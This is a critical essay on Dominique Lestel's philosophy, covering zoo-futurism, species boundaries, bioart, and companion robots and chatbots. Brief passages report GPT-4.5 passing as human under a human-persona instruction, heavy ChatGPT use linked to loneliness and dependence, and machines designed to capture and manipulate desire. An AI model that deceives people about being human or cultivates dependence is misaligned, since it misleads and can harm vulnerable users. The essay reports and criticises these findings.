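In a 2013 lecture at a Paris art school, Lestel first used the word "zoo-futurism" for the idea that humans could become more animal, in their bodies as well as their minds. He developed the idea in two articles, *« Posture Zoo-futuriste » et réanimalisation de l'humain* (2020), in the journal *Anthropologica*, and *The Animal as the Future of the Human* (2022).

The 2022 article returns to the search for a uniquely human trait, the *propre de l'homme*, which supposedly takes humans out of the animal world. Lestel notes that many species have traits of their own without ceasing to be animals. Nobody thinks this of elephants because of their trunks. Anyone who proposes such a trait for humans also faces four difficulties:

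1. Ethologists have found nearly every candidate, in some form, in another species.
2. The concepts are often inadequate. The primatologist Barbara King suggests that a chimpanzee mother who lets her son steal her food, and nobody else, is passively teaching him what to eat. Whether only humans teach then depends on what counts as teaching.
3. Westerners may be describing themselves rather than humanity. Other peoples have skills that Westerners lost or never had, and Lestel includes dealing with ghosts.
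4. The remaining candidates are nearly all cognitive, and AI is overtaking people at those. Lestel's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go player in 2017. He adds that nobody can name a thing that humans can do and a machine never could.

He considers the fourth the most serious, and the release of ChatGPT later in 2022 has made it more so. Unlike the others, it threatens the prestige of traits such as language and reasoning, since it is harder to believe that reasoning lifts humans above nature when a machine can do it. Language could still separate humans from other animals, because a program's ability to write essays does not show that other animals can.

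Lestel replaces such a trait with his older view that humans are the animals best able to form ties with other species, through their metabolism as well as their behaviour, thought and culture. AI threatens this definition less, because a program has no metabolism. The first difficulty still applies, because other species also mix widely. A cleaner wrasse, for example, picks parasites off dozens of kinds of fish. Humans probably form ties with the most species, given how many they keep, hunt, train and study, but much of that closeness is found on farms and in laboratories and is not the kind he hopes for.

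In the *Anthropologica* article, Lestel distinguishes six stages by which someone might pass from one species towards another. Their order is logical and not historical:

1. People imagine it in fiction, as in Jacques Tourneur's film *Cat People* (1942), about a woman whose family descends from panthers.
2. They imitate animals. Konrad Lorenz seemed to turn into a bird or a dog while he lectured, and today's "human pups" dress and behave as dogs.
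3. They use devices, such as Anne Cleary and Denis Connolly's helmets, whose mirrors and lenses imitate the field of view of a chameleon or a horse.
4. They change their own metabolism, by infection, parasites or food.
5. They give birth to an animal. The artist Ai Hasegawa acts this out with a dolphin in a 2013 video.
6. They leave animals behind for plants or fungi. The anthropologist Natasha Myers dances the movements of plants.

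Lestel acknowledges that the article is speculative, that he did no fieldwork for it, and that none of the artists he lists calls their work zoo-futurist. He writes that a growing number of people want to become more animal, but gives no figures.

Lestel presents zoo-futurism as an alternative to the transhumanists' dream of perfect, immortal machines. In both cases, individuals use technology to redesign their own bodies, and a transhumanist who believes in the freedom to do so could hardly object to somebody who wants a bat's hearing. But the two groups differ in what they hope to become, and Lestel's volunteers would accept the infection and danger that transhumanists want to escape.

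### What a species is

Lestel argues that biologists don't agree on what a species is. This is his reply to the objection most people would make, that everyone belongs by nature to one species and can't join another. Ernst Mayr and Theodosius Dobzhansky defined species by reproductive isolation, and George Gaylord Simpson by continuity over geological time. Lestel cites a count of between 9 and 23 definitions. He relies most on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who wrote that the cynic's definition, that species are whatever competent taxonomists recognise as species, was the most accurate.

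Kitcher gives Lestel little support. He opened his 1984 article with the cynic's definition but went on to defend "pluralistic realism", the view that there are several legitimate ways of dividing organisms into species and that the divisions are real. The rival definitions give different results for bacteria, which don't mate, and for oaks that interbreed. But under all of them a person is human and stays human after an injection, so vague boundaries between populations don't make it possible for an individual to change species.

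Lestel is more convincing when he says that people defend the border between humans and other animals on moral grounds. Breeders have crossed other species since the Neolithic, and most Eurasians carry some Neanderthal genes. Yet in 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended stopping the development of any embryo that mixed humans and another species at the two-cell stage, and making projects unrelated to fertility a crime. Lestel follows the philosopher Peter Morris, who sees no rational basis for these restrictions and suspects disgust at mixed categories. But there is a better reason for caution in at least one of Lestel's examples, the 2011 advice from Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences against giving monkeys human neurons to increase their abilities. Such a monkey might suffer in ways nobody could foresee, which should concern Lestel more than most people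 because he regards animals as subjects.

### Bats, horse blood and science fiction

Lestel treats contemporary art as a laboratory in which people try out new ways of living, and he discusses two works in both articles. In the summer of 1999, Eduardo Kac put a remote-controlled robot bat in a cave at Rotterdam zoo with more than 300 Egyptian fruit bats. According to the Video Data Bank, people and bats became aware of each other through sonar, whose frequencies the system converted. Lestel says the device allows a human to become a bat among bats. *Darker Than Night*, the entry in the Archive of Digital Art, more modestly calls it a means of "mediating relations of empathy".

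The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that a person who imagines flying and using sonar learns only what it would be like for that person to behave as a bat does. Lestel accepts something similar about the chameleon helmets. He says that we cannot see as another species sees, but that we can learn to see ourselves differently. Kac's visitors may have learned to do so. The robot bat also complicates the 2011 warning, because this artificial animal brought people closer to living ones. It suggests judging connective technologies by whether their users go on to pay more attention to animals, a test the earlier essay lacked.

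The second work, by the French artists Marion Laval-Jeantet and Benoît Mangin, used horse blood and took four years to prepare, according to Pirson's *Art Orienté Objet* (2014). We Make Money Not Art's *Que le cheval vive en moi (May the horse live in me)* (2011) describes how Laval-Jeantet took horse immunoglobulins (antibodies) for several months. Then, at a gallery in Ljubljana in February 2011, Mangin injected her with horse plasma. She wore stilts with hooves. In UC Santa Cruz's *Marion Laval-Jeantet and Benoit Mangin*, she recalls feeling "extra-human", powerful and nervous, with "the emotionalism of an herbivore". Lestel reports that her biological rhythms changed for weeks.

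Lestel gives such works a special place because they go beyond psychology and change the body. Doctors have injected people with horse serum since the 1890s, first against diphtheria and still today against snake bites. Many of those patients developed rashes and fevers, but they are not known to have felt like horses. Laval-Jeantet knew what was in the syringe, had prepared for years and was wearing hooves. I do not doubt her account of how she felt, but the preparation probably explains more of it than the plasma does.

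Lestel expects academic philosophers to dismiss zoo-futurism as science fiction. He accepts the description and thinks philosophy needs more science fiction. He thinks philosophers should imagine worlds unlike this one, check whether they are coherent, and look at the present from them. These worlds can be improbable, so the aim is not forecasting, and they should not be a coded way of talking about something else, such as capitalism. He also wants more than the usual thought experiment, like the brain in a vat, which illustrates an idea the philosopher already had. He takes from Stengers an interest in characters, because a hypothesis looks different once somebody has to live with its consequences. The *Guide* in the Oldsmobile was an early attempt at this kind of writing.

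The method suits questions such as what a person would gain or lose by living partly as a bat. It is less useful for supporting Lestel's claim that zoo-futurism is a growing trend, which needs evidence rather than a scenario. He does make one prediction that others can check, as he is willing to bet that in twenty or fifty years more people will accept the wish to change species.

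## Robots and AI as partners in a shared life, from 2013

Lestel spent 2013–14 in the computer science department of the University of Tokyo, nearly thirty years after working among engineers at Bull. In a 2023 profile, Tokyo College said that a fellowship from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science funded the stay, but its later profile dates that fellowship to 2017 and lists him as working full-time for the CNRS, France's national research organisation, in 2013–14. Lestel thanks the CNRS in *How Machines Force Us to Rethink What It Means to Be Living*, which he wrote during that year, so the 2023 profile has probably mixed up two stays. The article came out in 2017 but cites nothing published after 2013, so its ideas may date from only two or three years after his warning about artificial animals.

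In 2017–18 he returned to the laboratory of Gentiane Venture, a French roboticist then at the Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology who later moved to the University of Tokyo. Her group sees robotics as "an art of living together", according to NAVER LABS Europe's *Close encounters with robots* (2023). She and Lestel have worked since 2017 on an "ethology of robots and AIs". In 2018–19 he was a fellow at a Stanford research centre, where, according to the Berggruen Institute, he was writing about "existential machines". He was at the University of Tokyo again from January to June 2025. He kept his ENS post throughout, and AI-PHI introduced him as teaching there in October 2025.

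### James's sweetheart and Turing's club

Existential robotics is Lestel's name for the design of robots that people can come to treat as living companions. His case starts from a 1908 note by the American philosopher William James, who imagined an "automatic sweetheart", a mechanical woman who behaved exactly like a real one. James thought nobody would accept her as an equivalent, because people want sympathy and recognition and value affectionate behaviour mainly as a sign of the mind behind it. On Lestel's reading, she fails because she gives James no chance to believe that she cares about him, whatever may be going on inside her. The reading is fair, since James does write of a consciousness "believed in". On this view, love depends on what I think the other person thinks of me, which Lestel calls a second-person perspective.

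Belief is hard to observe, so Lestel turns to Alan Turing for a more practical approach. In Turing's 1950 test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and the computer passes if the interrogator takes it for the person. Lestel reads this as a procedure for joining a club. A candidate counts as intelligent if an existing member lets it in, even through trickery, so nobody has to define intelligence first. He also finds it odd that Turing assesses the ability to communicate by taking away voices, faces and touch.

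The comparison with a club leaves out that Turing's interrogator is trying to expose the machine. Lestel describes a machine's intelligence as an "existential contract", which depends partly on people's desire to regard the machine as living, but Turing's test would be worthless if the interrogator wanted the machine to win. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, at the University of California, San Diego, ran the test with five-minute conversations and found that interrogators picked GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a human persona, as the human 73% of the time. The interrogators who mistook it for a person would not necessarily have accepted it into the club once they knew it was a machine.

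### What is living for me?

Lestel extends this reasoning from love and intelligence to life. Biologists look for conditions that all living beings meet, and have trouble classifying viruses. Lestel thinks that anyone who identifies a being as alive helps determine the answer, so he replaces "What is a living being?" with "What is a living being for me?" He answers that it is whoever can share my existence, which makes biologists "only consultants". He then turns to the second person and says that you are living for me if I find in you a will, a desire or simply a point of view that encounters mine, and that it helps if your point of view is directed at me.

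He also gives a general version, in which the living beings are all those that at least one other living being recognises as living. This definition is circular, and different sets of beings can satisfy it. The empty set does, and so does a set of two robots that each register the other as alive and recognise nothing else. The definition therefore can't pick out the living beings in the world unless one already knows that some of them are living.

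Lestel could reasonably start with himself, but the "for me" version of his definition has a worse problem. He says that a being that biologists fully accept as living, but that fails to convince me, will not count as living in my life. A hen in a factory shed is living by the general definition, since other hens recognise her, but she may not be living for a customer who never thinks about her. Lestel should find this uncomfortably close to Malebranche's view of the howling dog.

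### Slot machines and puppets

Lestel writes that people must want a living machine to get one, although wanting a machine to be alive does not make it so. He therefore gives a central place to "libidinal machines", which arouse and manipulate desire. The Swiss artist Christian Denisart gave the simple example of a coffee machine that people would become attached to if it had wheels and eyes.

The main example comes from the anthropologist Natasha Schüll, who studied machine gambling in Las Vegas. Players described a state they called "the zone", in which they lost track of time, money and their own bodies. It required solitude, speed and a feeling of choice, all of which the designers supplied. One player said the point was to win credit so as to sit there longer. Lestel admits it would be "dangerous" to apply this directly to robots, but he takes from it the hypothesis that a living being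 is an agent that squats in another's affections. By that definition, a slot machine should be a strong candidate for a living being, yet gamblers can lose their savings to one without regarding it as a companion.

Lestel's comparison with puppets, which he had applied to artificial life in Brussels in 1993, works better. The historian of puppetry Sally Jane Norman reports that puppeteers speak of the "surprises" their figures have in store. A clumsy way of moving that is a nuisance at first may become the character's most expressive feature. Lestel thinks robots depend on staging too, and that most roboticists ignore this. He complains that Cynthia Breazeal's book about her sociable robot Kismet draws only on engineering and psychology.

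Lestel also claims that only Western culture sharply separates the living from the inert, which goes too far. Japanese uses the verb *iru* to say that a person or an animal is there, and *aru* for things. But plants take *aru*, and speakers sometimes use *iru* for robots, so the distinction depends more on apparent self-movement than on biology. Cultures do seem to draw the line in different places, and most of Lestel's argument requires only that.

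The comparison also implies that a companion robot has a puppeteer, the company that writes its software and can stop supporting it. Lestel does not discuss this in 2017.

### The replaced robot dog

A child who has lived for some time with an Aibo, Sony's robot dog, may be distraught if somebody wants to replace it with an identical one, even though the dog only simulated affection. Lestel calls this the "non-transitivity of the simulation of affects", meaning that simulated feelings on one side can produce real ones on the other. He concludes that, within a relational view, affection and simulated affection do not differ, and that a robot eventually becomes a living being if people keep treating it as one.

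Lestel is right that losing a robot can distress people. He gives no source for his example of the child, but Japanese owners have held temple funerals for Aibos that Sony would no longer repair. It is less clear that the simulated affection causes the distress, because children also become attached to blankets, which simulate nothing. In 2008 the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed young children a box that appeared to copy objects. Children with a favourite toy or blanket mostly wanted the original back, and a few refused to let anyone copy it.

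The evidence about Paro, a robot seal that many care homes use, is similar. Lestel says that Paro comes alive because the affection it lavishes on people leads them to love it. In a 2017 trial with 415 Australian care-home residents who had dementia, Wendy Moyle and her colleagues compared Paro with the same seal switched off. The working seal engaged residents more but otherwise had little advantage. Lestel can accept this more easily than a roboticist can, since his view already includes teddy bears. But the result makes the robot's response to us, on which the second-person view rests, less important than he suggests.

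Lestel rejects the charge, which most critics would make, that a child attached to an Aibo robot dog is deceiving itself. *La relation empathique homme/robot* (2021) describes the process as projection, in which people use their empathy to give robots emotions that the robots don't have. This is often harmless with something like a soft toy and more disturbing with a humanoid. Lestel calls the alleged self-deception "self-hypnosis" and answers that the charge would apply only to pure perception, as when a child mistakes a coat for a burglar and can correct the error by turning on the light. A child with an Aibo has arranged part of its life around the dog, and seeing the circuit board will not undo that.

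This reply shows that the bond is real, but not that the robot is alive. People can share a life and still be wrong about who they share it with. A woman who learns after twenty years that her husband feigned affection to get her money did have a marriage, but she will usually feel that something was always missing from it. So the difference between affection and its simulation matters inside the relationship, where Lestel says it disappears.

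Lestel could say that he only ever meant "living for me." His critics would then have little to dispute, because they agree that the child is attached to the Aibo robot dog and that this changes how the child lives. They deny that anything can go well or badly for the robot, and the child's tears are not evidence either way.

### Rights and responsibility

Lestel neither defends robot rights nor rejects them outright. He is equally unimpressed by engineers who say their robots are no more than toasters and by analytic philosophers who simply want to apply the framework of human rights to robots. He thinks the questions of whether a robot can be responsible for something, and whether people have duties towards it, are a small part of a larger question about how robots affect our idea of the living. He would rather ask whether societies are ready to give robots a place in which, like humans,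 they can "make real choices".

This would be of little help to a court. If a companion robot injures a child, the court has to decide who pays, even if the household is still negotiating the robot's status. The manufacturer might use the idea of real choices to avoid liability.

### Sophia and the insurrectionary machines

In *Machines insurrectionnelles*, Lestel and Killoffer (2021) present robots as AI with a body that is neither animal nor vegetable, and with which people constantly have to negotiate. An insurrectionary machine matters because of its frictions with humans, and it lives with them more than it performs a task. The title does not refer to a robot revolt. Killoffer, a cartoonist, questioned the text rather than illustrating it, by drawing the comic strip he thought it might have been.

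The book drew notice mainly outside academic philosophy, including a review on the Charybde bookshop's blog and an interview with both men on the video site Blast, but it still has academic readers. The Grenoble philosopher Ménissier (2026) lists it in *Esprit critique et IA*, a lecture on universities and generative AI, as a work on the continuity between living beings and machines, a description that understates the book's focus on friction.

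The main example in Lestel's Paris talk in October 2025 was Sophia, a humanoid robot that Hanson Robotics built in 2015 and to which Saudi Arabia later granted citizenship. Sophia gives interviews and appears at conferences. Lestel asked what such machines are for if they have no practical use. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had dismissed Sophia in 2018, saying that it was to AI what conjuring is to real magic. Lestel groups Sophia with the idols, dolls and puppets that people have made since the Palaeolithic. He thinks historians of technology have neglected all of these objects because they don't do anything useful.

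He argued that these machines need an ethology. Iyad Rahwan and colleagues had made a similar proposal, called "machine behaviour", in *Nature* in 2019, borrowing Tinbergen's questions about how an animal's behaviour works, develops and evolves. Their programme is closer to what Lestel calls realist ethology. Lestel's own ethology would have to include the people who live with the machine and the observer who interprets them all. It would also need long observation of particular robots in particular homes, which the 2017 article does not include.

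According to AIPHI, which hosted the talk, Lestel also said that humanoids disrupt language. When a friend says "I'm exhausted", one can ask what happened. A machine can produce the same sentence without having a tired body or a bad day. When it is this easy to "speak from nowhere", listeners may start to doubt everyone. Lestel had found the same effect in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story "The Sandman", where a young man falls in love with the automaton Olimpia. After she is exposed as a machine, lovers in the town ask their sweethearts to sing slightly out of time to prove that they are not dolls.

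A company trained the machine, chose its manner and earns money from what it says, so "from nowhere" is not quite accurate. Lestel comes closer to recognising this commercial interest with "existential capitalism", his term for a market in artificial companions that console people for being only human. The psychoanalyst Serge Tisseron has also written about this market. In *Notes for a philosophy at the age of artificial intelligences*, Labourdette describes Tisseron's 2026 book on "maternal machines" as an analysis of the attachment and dependence that chatbots produce.

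### The 2011 warning and the new companions

In "Emerging Hybrids", Lestel called companion machines "emotional traps". In the article from his Tokyo year, he describes almost the same mechanism, with social robots as a trap that captures people's desire to "make life" with them. But he no longer objects to the trap, which he now sees as the way a robot gains a place among the living. He does not explain the change or cite the earlier essay. He also drops that essay's main question, whether people with artificial animals would notice the loss of real ones.

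Lestel returned to this worry in January 2018, when he, Venture and Chrulew organised a workshop on robots and politics. Their invitation, the French Embassy in Tokyo's *Workshop Ecotic 2018* (2018), is close to a statement on AI risk. They foresee organisms and artificial agents competing for the resources of a planet too small for both, and ask what will happen to friendship when anyone can have artificial friends who are "perfect". They also claim that data centres already consumed 15% of total energy. That figure was far too high, since the usual estimate for 2018 is about 1% of the world's electricity, but the share has grown since, which strengthens their concern.

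Lestel and his colleagues worried about machines that use up resources and are pleasant company, which they could do while obeying every instruction, whereas much of the debate on AI risk is about machines that escape human control. They put twelve questions to their speakers, who included Paro's inventor, Takanori Shibata, and asked for creative answers. They proposed no regulation. Lestel's later teaching does not suggest much enthusiasm for regulators either. The ENS course list (2024) includes his seminar on anarchism, which covers the challenges of AI and the wish to bring other-than-human beings into politics.

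One can believe both that people share their lives with machines and that companies exploit this. Lestel offers no way to tell a good shared life from a bad one. A sensible test of his "connective" technologies was whether users went on to pay more attention to animals. The equivalent test for a machine companion is whether its owner gets on better or worse with other people.

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI came close to testing this in 2025. They had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk more. The result is a reason to worry about heavy users, but it provides little evidence about companions in general.

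Something like the replaced Aibo happened on a large scale in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5. So many users protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. In a 2026 paper, Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest. Some users had lost a tool they worked with, and others a companion. Lai found that having no choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. The protest supports Lestel's view of how strong such bonds can be, although GPT-5, unlike the second Aibo, was noticeably different from what it replaced, so some users may just have liked it less. GPT-4o's users also had less control than a household that has its robot dog at home and negotiates its place there, because a company could remove a member of their hybrid community overnight.

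In *IA quelqu'un ?*, the French writer Hecht (2026) describes the kind of encounter that interests Lestel, with a machine that had no face or body. ChatGPT had helped him edit a novel, and at first he sensed nobody there. Then, in one long conversation, it seemed to be confiding in him, and he was shaken. Lestel would advise him to stop asking whether there is someone behind the screen and to consider what sort of life they might share. Hecht asks first whether there is something there, and then what relationship people should have with these machines if there is. The encounter has made him more curious about the first question.
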